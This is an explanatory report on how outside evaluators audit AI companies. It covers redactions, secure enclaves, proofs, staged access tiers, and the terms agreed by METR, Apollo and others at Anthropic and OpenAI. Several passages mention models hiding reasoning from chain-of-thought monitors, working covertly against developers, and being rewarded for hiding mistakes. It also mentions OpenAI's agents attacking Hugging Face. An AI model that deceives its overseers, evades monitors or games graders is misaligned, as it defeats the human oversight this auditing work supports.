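Withholding records can slow an audit. Reuters reports that the Hugging Face investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit. Withholding code can also slow an audit, according to Casper and colleagues, because developers often spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, and an auditor without those settings has to repeat some of that work.

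### When the secret is the evidence

A company can usually protect a secret by giving the auditor a different record, but not when the secret is what the auditor needs to judge. A person familiar with past dealings between laboratories and evaluators told Reuters that the laboratories' secrets overlap with what evaluators need to judge, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions.

A new model architecture could be a company's most valuable discovery, so keeping it secret seems reasonable, and Anthropic can remove some architectural details from METR's reports. But the architecture could also be the best reason to doubt the company's monitoring. If it let a model do much more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor reading the chain of thought could miss a dangerous plan.

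The speed of research at Anthropic raises the same problem. An outsider can't judge whether the acceleration will continue without knowing its cause, which is what Anthropic most wanted to keep from its rivals. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different conclusion. That gives readers more reason to want to see the evidence, or at least to hear from someone else who has. METR also found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. It wrote that the public must rely on METR's judgement "more than we consider ideal".

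A second auditor could read the same evidence in confidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion. This would test METR's judgement without revealing anything to rivals, though each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A neutral person could also settle disputes about what to publish, because a company deciding alone has an obvious reason to claim that embarrassing passages contain secrets. Casper and colleagues propose a similar process for access, to settle a developer's objections to particular requests from an auditor.

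### How accountants and bank examiners handle secrets

Accountants see companies' contracts, prices and unpublished results every year, and the same large firms often audit direct competitors. According to Casper and colleagues, the profession limits leaks by training auditors to handle confidential material, having them sign non-disclosure clauses, and agreeing terms of engagement with each client. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for firms that audit listed companies, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts their conflicts of interest. This is good evidence that outsiders can regularly see valuable secrets without ruining the companies that own them.

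A financial auditor publishes a short opinion and keeps the supporting papers private. Readers can make sense of the opinion because accounting rules specify, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. No comparable rules define when the risk of losing control of a model is "low", so financial auditing gives less reason to think the public can rely on an AI auditor's verdict without seeing the reasons. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She also thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. If she is right, today's redactions delay the standards that would let the public rely on a short verdict.

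Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more hopeful about adapting audit practice from other industries. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to try to confirm or refute. This would give an audit a clearer question to answer, but the evaluator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and other experts might disagree.

Financial audits also rely heavily on law. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish audited accounts, and their executives may not mislead the auditor. METR's access to Anthropic, by contrast, depends on the company's consent. Financial auditors still have a problem with independence, because the companies they audit generally pay them, whereas METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work.

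UA.News reports that Anthropic has compared METR's presence to the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of experience to draw on, while METR has six people at Anthropic. He gives no figures for the banks, but six people would struggle to read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces.

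Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. They work for public supervisors, and a bank can't choose more agreeable examiners or end their access when it dislikes a finding. American law lets a bank show its supervisor privileged documents without losing the right to withhold them from others. An AI company that shows privileged documents to a private auditor may lose that right.

In return, bank examiners keep most of what they find secret, normally including their rating of the bank. Secret supervision can still protect the public, because the supervisor can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives. METR can't do any of these things and has to rely largely on what it publishes, so redactions limit its influence more than secrecy limits a bank examiner's.

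## How can confidential records be examined without leaking?

A company can redact secrets from an auditor's report, but by then the auditor has already seen them. Other arrangements limit what the auditor can see or take away. The simplest is a supervised room, and the most elaborate is a mathematical proof that the auditor can check without opening the files. All of them have a drawback for the auditor, usually less freedom to explore the records.

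### Supervised rooms and company laptops

The company can put the records on a computer with no network connection in a supervised room. The auditor shows identification, hands over any phone, and reads while an employee watches. At the end of the day, the auditor leaves with notes, which the company may want to check first. OpenAI used a similar room for the authors who sued it in California.

For longer work, a company can lend the auditor a laptop. The company decides which files the laptop can open, logs the ones the auditor reads, and sets the account to expire on an agreed date. Jacob Charnock and colleagues list such controls in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, along with escorts and background checks, and note that other industries use them routinely.

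These measures work well against bulk copying, since nobody can memorise a terabyte of text, but they do little to stop an auditor from remembering that a technique failed, which is the kind of secret companies worry about most. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company takeovers. When a firm considers buying a rival, a few people study the rival's confidential information and stay out of any decision where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. In an audit, one or two auditors would read the most sensitive records on site, under a stricter non-disclosure agreement, and tell their colleagues only the conclusions.

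A company could also divide the records among several auditors so that none of them sees everything. But if one auditor reads the grader code and another reads the incident notes, both may miss that an incident began the week staff changed a grader.

An auditor in a supervised room can read freely and follow up surprises, which works well for studying emails, tickets and other records of decisions. Searching a training corpus there is harder, because the auditor can use only the software that the company installs. The auditor also can't take a document away to show another expert, and the company can see which files the auditor opened, so it has time to prepare an explanation. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that stop the company from observing or influencing an auditor's tests, which is hard with an employee in the room.

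### Sending the question to the data

With a remote query, the auditor sends a program to the company's computer and receives only the answer. The non-profit OpenMined makes software for this called PySyft. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the steps in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The data owner first publishes a mock version of the data, with the same format but invented contents. The auditor writes a program using the mock data and submits it, with rules for how it may run and who gets the result. The owner reads the program, approves it and runs it on the real data.

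Suppose an auditor wants to know how often graders saw a model's chain of thought. The developer provides a mock log of grader inputs, and the auditor writes a program that counts the inputs containing passages from the model's reasoning. The developer's staff check that the program doesn't copy the log, then run it on a million real inputs. The auditor receives only the count, such as 80,000, and never sees the tasks or the graders.

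This protects the log very well, but the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the program on the real log. The mock data can also mislead the auditor. If the real log stores some of the reasoning in a compressed form that the mock log lacks, the program will miss it and may report zero. An auditor reading the real log would notice the strange entries and ask about them. The developer also reads the program, so the auditor's method isn't private, although *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) mentions that OpenMined was working on ways to hide researchers' code as well as their data.

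Answers can leak secrets even when the records stay where they are. Suppose an auditor asks how many documents in a corpus mention a certain drug, and the answer is 4,812. The auditor asks again, leaving out one hospital's website, and the answer is 4,811. The auditor now knows that exactly one page in the corpus from that website mentions the drug. Hurel and colleagues include differential privacy among the safeguards for this type of problem. It adds random noise to each answer so that no single document makes a noticeable difference. If the noise is typically about ten in either direction, nobody can tell 4,812 from 4,811. But an auditor also couldn't tell whether the corpus contained three leaked test questions or none, so noise suits questions about large quantities better than searches for rare faults.

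### How a secure enclave works

With a secure enclave, the auditor relies less on the developer's honesty, because the hardware reports which program is running. An enclave also lets both sides contribute secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain the four-part mechanism in *Double Blind Evals*.

- **Isolation.** When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the program holds in memory. Even someone who removed the memory from the machine would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
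- **Remote attestation.** The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it. The auditor, who has built the same software from its public source code, checks that the hashes match. The auditor also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
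- **Encrypted inputs.** The signed report contains a public key that belongs to this enclave alone. Each side uses it to set up an encrypted connection, so its data becomes readable only inside the enclave.
- **A limited output.** The program releases the result that both sides agreed to, and the enclave shuts down.

In the classic illustration, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the program's signed hash before sending a number.

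The enclave runs the agreed program without checking whether it is safe. If the program contains an instruction to send the auditor's test questions to the developer, the enclave will carry it out, so both sides need to read the code first. This is awkward when the code is itself a trade secret. OpenMined's solution is to let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that multiplies two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection.

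### What the pilots tested

OpenMined ran a first pilot in 2024 with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic, using only public material. GPT-2, an old model with at most 1.5 billion weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, computing and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. An auditor who needed 50 separate queries at that pace would spend more than 22 hours on discussion and approval.

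The 2026 pilot used real confidential material. Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from 2025. The test questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI, a non-profit research institute on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

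Trask and colleagues report that the procedure worked, but they give no scores and don't state the model's size. The model ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it had fewer than 40 billion weights if each took two bytes and all of them had to fit on the chip. The reports on both pilots put the slowdown from using an enclave at under 5%, but neither includes its own measurement. The later report cites Nvidia, which makes the chip.

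AVERI also had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that handled its questions. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system exactly, because that requires private keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Enclaves are meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was the party AVERI was hiding its questions from. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

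*Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud service, mentions three types of attack on enclave hardware. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. In an active attack, someone interferes with the machine while it runs. Memory aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory, which can let an attacker bypass the chip's protections. Manufacturers can correct some of these flaws with updates, and an auditor can refuse to use a chip whose signed report shows an outdated version. But whoever owns the building has the best opportunity to tamper with the hardware, which is a good reason not to put the enclave in the developer's data centre.

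The largest commercial models need many AI chips working together. *Attestable Audits* reported in 2025 that enclaves didn't yet support this, and the 2026 team describes it as its next step. The timing of messages between chips might also reveal how a model is built. These problems matter less for internal records than for models, because an ordinary processor can search text or logs without running a model. But neither pilot examined a developer's training data, grader logs or emails, and no other published pilot appears to have either.

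### A secret test against a secret corpus

Suppose an auditor has a private test of 500 questions, and a model answered 450 of them correctly. The auditor wants to know whether the questions were in the training data. The developer won't show the data, and the auditor won't show the questions because the developer could then train on them.

The auditor and the developer agree on a program that splits each test question into runs of 13 words, as in an ordinary search for test contamination. The program keeps these runs in memory while it reads the training corpus, and counts the questions with at least one match. Both sides read the program, check the enclave's signed report, then encrypt their data and send it to the enclave. Streaming 300 terabytes at ten gigabits a second would take almost three days. The program then sends the auditor the count, 35, and shuts down.

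The auditor can use that number to work out how much the matches could have raised the score, without knowing which 35 questions matched. In the worst case for the developer, the model got all 35 right because it had seen them. It would still have answered 415 of the other 465 correctly, or 89%, so contamination of this kind hardly affected the score. If the program had printed "300", the score could have been badly inflated, and the auditor would have good reason to write a new test.

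The count proves only that 35 questions each shared a run of 13 words with the text the developer supplied. The developer might have supplied a cleaned copy. To prevent this, the developer could give the auditor a hash of the corpus before training begins, and the program could check that the text in the enclave produces the same hash. A matching hash still wouldn't show that the model was trained on this corpus and nothing else, which proof of training data tries to establish.

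The auditor also can't read the matching passages. Some of the 35 may be false alarms, such as questions that quote a famous speech. The program could list which questions matched, letting the auditor compare the model's scores on matched and unmatched questions, but the auditor still wouldn't know where the passages came from. Someone reading the corpus might come across a forum where people discuss the answers in their own words, or a set of exercises written to imitate the test. The program would miss both because it wasn't written to look for them. Researchers found passports in CommonPool by examining a sample of the images themselves. An enclave could similarly release a random sample of documents, but those documents would no longer be secret.

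Both sides could misuse the program. An auditor who submitted a single sentence from a rival's private database would learn from the count, 1 or 0, whether the developer had it. A developer who received the count could submit guessed questions in place of its real corpus to find out what was in the test. The agreement should therefore set a minimum number of questions, limit how often the program runs, and send the count only to the auditor.

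### Proofs that need no access to the records

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The auditor doesn't need to trust a chip maker or a cloud company, only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. In 2023 Choi and colleagues ruled out such proofs as a way to verify training because they were too slow. For language models, proving a whole training run still takes far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the computing requirements reported for earlier systems with those of its own system.

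| What the proof covers | Model | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a simple statistical model | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation |
| One step of training | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| One step of training | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| A finished model's result on 512 tokens of text | A language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

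At 882 seconds a step, proving 100,000 training steps for VGG-11 would take about 2.8 years. A language model with 13 billion weights is more than a thousand times larger than VGG-11.

Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving something easier, which is how a model scores on text the auditor chooses. The auditor first picks a measure, such as the average penalty for wrong predictions that developers use in pretraining. The developer then commits to the model's weights by publishing a short string that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the text only after this, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer runs the model on the text and sends the result with a proof, which the auditor can check in under half a second.

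This proves how a particular model performs, not how it was trained. An unusually low penalty on biomedical text would fit a developer's claim to have trained the model on such text, but other training might have the same effect. A very low penalty on one passage may suggest that the model memorised it, but an ordinary penalty doesn't show that the passage was absent from the training data. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a proof as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

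The 131 seconds is a total calculated from separate measurements of the model's operations on artificial data, not the time of one complete proof. It covers a passage of a few hundred words, so testing 1,000 such passages at the same rate would take about a day and a half. Committing to the weights of a model this size would take roughly another half hour, but the developer has to do this only once. The developer also sees the auditor's text, which an enclave would hide, so the auditor can't safely reuse it.

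For most internal records, proofs limit auditors even more than enclaves do. A proof can confirm the result of a calculation that both sides specified in advance, but it can't show an auditor why staff dropped a safety dataset.

### Deciding when an auditor sees more

A company might reasonably refuse to open everything to an auditor it has never worked with. Under staged access, the auditor starts with limited material and gets more later. Three proposals from 2026 describe in detail what each stage contains, but they are much less clear about how an auditor gets from one to the next.

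Brundage and colleagues call their four stages AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level describes how much confidence an audit can justify, which determines the auditors' access. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level and duration | Internal records the auditor would see | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months | A few documents about one system; attestations about training | Differences between documents and practice; undeclared training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
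| AAL-2: months | Parts of the training data; samples of training and test logs; compute, decision and incident records | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: several years | Training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; anything else the auditor asks to examine | Deception that also compromises the auditor's monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
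| AAL-4: continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The largest change for internal records comes at AAL-2, when auditors start checking samples of them. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that this level could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic was about long enough to qualify as AAL-2, but it covered only one question.

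Brundage and colleagues would match the audit level to the risk a company's systems pose and the harm a mistaken audit could do, so an auditor doesn't earn AAL-2 by completing AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and AAL-2 as a goal for the leading developers. They suggest defining leading developers as companies whose systems came within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They leave open who should decide on levels beyond these recommendations, and want evidence from future audits to inform the choice.

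Charnock and colleagues describe three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for tests of dangerous abilities. At AL1, an auditor can query the model and receives minimal information about its training data, such as which topics and websites the developer excluded. At AL2, the auditor also learns what proportion of the data could help someone cause harm, and how much of it got past the filters. At AL3, the developer explains in detail how it assembled the data and lets the auditor run controlled queries on it. For internal tests, the developer provides only bare assertions at AL1, a description of the methods at AL2, and full reports and transcripts at AL3. Their scheme has no separate category for records of safety-training decisions, so an auditor could have AL3 access without seeing why a developer changed a reward.

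The model's abilities determine which of these levels is suitable. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a major step or when the release decision depends on the auditor's results. They also think AL3 may be suitable if tools such as enclaves can protect the company's secrets. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But they tie how much a company might disclose to how it weighs accuracy against security, which in practice leaves the choice with the company.

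In their framework for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels and tie access to the purpose of the evaluation. An auditor should request only what that purpose requires. The developer can then look up the risks of sharing that material in the framework's ratings table and choose safeguards to match. An auditor who wants more access may also have to pass background checks and an assessment of its own security. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, and the two sides share responsibility for the contract. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that decisions about access are still ad hoc, and their framework doesn't give anyone the power to overrule a developer that refuses access.

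### When a developer won't open the next stage

A developer can agree to staged access and then keep the auditor at the first stage indefinitely. This may happen even without bad faith. If auditors get more access only when there are signs of trouble, and those signs are in records they can't see yet, nothing will trigger the next stage. For example, an error let graders see Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought. An auditor at AAL-1 would have received an attestation about the training, but if the people who wrote it didn't know about the error, the auditor would have had no reason to ask for the logs.

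Brundage and colleagues want the contract to state in advance when access will expand. For example, the auditor could choose 300 grader inputs at random to examine in the first stage, and the developer could promise to open the full log if any of them contained the model's reasoning. A sample that size would almost certainly have exposed the Mythos Preview error but would probably miss a much rarer one, so rare errors need a different trigger, such as an employee's report through a protected channel.

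Brundage and colleagues propose that when an auditor and a company disagree about a request, they can appeal quickly to more senior people and then to an independent mediator. The mediator could read the disputed record in a supervised room and decide whether the company's reason for withholding it was good. This would help separate real trade secrets from embarrassing emails, but only if the company had agreed beforehand to accept the decision.

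When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to make an "adverse inference", counting the refusal against the company. They cite auditing standards for company accounts, under which an accountant who can't get enough evidence may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. That is a serious threat to a listed company, which needs audited accounts, but less so to an AI developer that can release a model without an auditor's approval. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and want clearer rules on which AI risks insurance covers. Until customers or insurers insist on a good report, an auditor stuck at the first stage can at least publish a list of the records it requested but didn't receive. METR partly did this in November, when it disclosed that Anthropic had denied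 a small number of its requests.

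## On what terms do outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step in his plan was to let in embedded evaluators, auditors who work inside a company's offices and systems for weeks or months. According to Reuters, he wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

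Both promises left most of the detail to the contracts. Employees of a large company can't open every file, so "employee-like access" could mean the permissions of a new recruit or those of a senior safety researcher. A company could also give up control over an auditor's conclusions and still remove the facts that support them. OpenAI's September statement allowed for this. In it, OpenAI said assessors should control their findings, but that both sides should agree on scope and access before testing and companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

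OpenAI had already tried an embedded evaluation that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.

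OpenAI could redact that summary, and the auditors could not independently disclose what it had redacted, although they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. If a topic is missing from such a summary, readers can't tell whether the auditors found nothing or OpenAI removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, dividing auditors into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, CNA reports. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the auditor can challenge them publicly. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, has similar publication rights and near-employee access.

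SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The auditor of what may be the report's most serious part therefore has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic has a reasonable case for checking such a review before publication, since it might contain information useful for making a weapon. But a right to approve the whole review also covers criticism of the company. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

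The six METR employees in the top tier have much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic excludes architecture because auditors may also work for other companies and the details could leak. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR may need this exception to judge Anthropic's monitoring, but Anthropic decides when it applies.

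The six also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents the six from discussing a confidential document with most of the colleagues best able to interpret it. The separation probably makes it easier for METR to work with several companies at once. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban on working at two laboratories at once can apply only to individuals.

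Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, Accenture's AI business. At the time, the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Faculty's planned work includes adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

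### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It describes some of that work as open-ended, with the groups choosing their own methods. The agreements it announced on 16 November 2026 give auditors more access to the company's records but assign each auditor a defined task.

Apollo Research has the task that depends most on internal records. Six of its staff are to spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo should receive unreleased models, training data, records of training interventions, relevant code, and reinforcement learning results with the rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo could compare the rewards with the reasoning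 to look for attempts in which a model planned something deceptive and still scored well.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps to this, because an embarrassing record may also contain a trade secret. A list of refused requests, with OpenAI's reason for each, would at least let Apollo see whether the refusals tended to concern the same subject.

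Apollo's staff must work on OpenAI's equipment and keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). They can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees help auditors find their blind spots.

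Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a grader rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, and that the team noticed but kept the affected checkpoint. Apollo could look for the first fact in the grader's code and logs. The second might exist only in people's memories, in which case Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions.

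The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken and a request for attestation makes the company check. But OpenAI also learns from the request what Apollo has heard. If only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI might guess who mentioned it, and employees who realise this may say less.

METR has agreed to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can sample that run's checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment was "less expansive" than one METR had proposed in October. METR had argued that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to the codebase, including the training code, and to infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. METR and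 OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

The other two organisations have different roles. Transluce, a research laboratory, will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs during post-training. It can see models and safety documents and talk to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and will help OpenAI debug training runs. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi considers this close to contract work.

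OpenAI defended the terms by pointing out that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and said it expected to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four claims about particular models and periods |
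| Access | Internal tools similar to those of the company's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records relevant to the claims |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material that is infeasible or risky to share, or contains intellectual property |
| Conversations | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Confidential discussion only with authorised employees |
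| Publication | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | Independent conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR starts with broad access at Anthropic and a short list of exceptions, while Apollo starts with a list of claims and sees what OpenAI considers relevant to them. METR is therefore more likely to come across a problem nobody had asked it to look for. But most of the public information about METR's terms comes from Anthropic, while most of it about Apollo's terms comes from Apollo, which had more reason than Anthropic to spell out the restrictions. METR has not yet published anything from its embedded work that shows how Anthropic's terms work in practice.

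Google and Meta shared internal information with METR on different terms in METR's early 2026 pilot, and they decided which of that information METR could disclose. xAI has also given METR access to models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### Control over the published report

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a type of contract the companies already used, which could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

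Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of the discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its summer pilot had been stricter, giving METR and Redwood no independent right to disclose major redactions.

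On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms of its own. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and auditors to disclose redactions and limits on their access. Developers replace their models so often that a report published six months late may describe faults in a system few people still use. Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet the request to disclose redactions. OpenAI's list of authorised employees is harder to reconcile with private interviews, because the company helps determine whom the auditor hears from.

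Even an auditor with the final say over a report can soften it. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, tone and clarity. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting auditors after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A publication clause can't prevent this, because an auditor who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful.

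### Reading a report without its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report on AI acceleration. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. These terms appear in METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch translated into German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR published its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

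METR added a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It says the table and other explanations in the report account for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can see roughly which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see, and be more cautious about those.

Outsiders can also test some of the remaining claims. METR's headline estimate is that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the index had been rising by ten points a year, it would now rise by 19. Anyone with access to Anthropic's released models can run similar tests and see whether the scores roughly follow that trend. The Indian Express notes that the report also covers three recent internal models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and gives the months when they finished training. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders could compare their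 scores with the trend too. But the codenames Anthropic gave METR differ from the ones it uses internally, so matching them to released models might take some guesswork.

METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI is much harder to check, because readers would need to know what else changed at Anthropic and by how much. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, as thezvi points out, so readers can't see what METR found.

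These redactions aren't a fair test of the embedded-evaluator agreement. The investigation began well before that programme and was separate from it, according to a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reproduced by ETV Bharat. Under the October terms, Anthropic can require redactions only in "narrow, predefined" categories (translated from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and much of the evidence about acceleration was information of this kind. If the categories include it, METR's next report could have similar gaps, though METR would be free to say that it thought the redactions unjustified.

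### Who chooses the auditors, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the organisations that examine them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can influence auditors without threatening them, because it can invite a more agreeable one next time.

But a company gains little credibility from choosing an auditor nobody trusts, and the chosen auditors have criticised the companies. METR said that Anthropic's August report understated how fast its research was accelerating, and Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI within weeks of their agreement. This is good evidence that auditors don't always stay silent when the company selects them. It doesn't show what they left out, and the Hugging Face report suggests that concern about future access can affect at least the tone.

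METR relies on donations instead of fees, but AI companies give it free access and tokens, the units in which they normally charge for use of their models. KSL reports that METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR therefore has some material ties to the companies, because losing the access and tokens would affect its other work as well as its audits.

Faculty's position is more awkward because its parent company, Accenture, has a commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture to bring Claude to large businesses. The companies were forming a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. A report that damaged confidence in Claude could make it harder for Accenture to sell Claude-related services. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include having no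 stake in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally.

Whether Faculty meets that standard depends on how separate it is from the rest of Accenture. Its staff might never deal with the people who sell Claude, and Accenture would risk its reputation if it interfered. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, says evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But in financial auditing, American law bars accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit, rather than relying on firms' good intentions.

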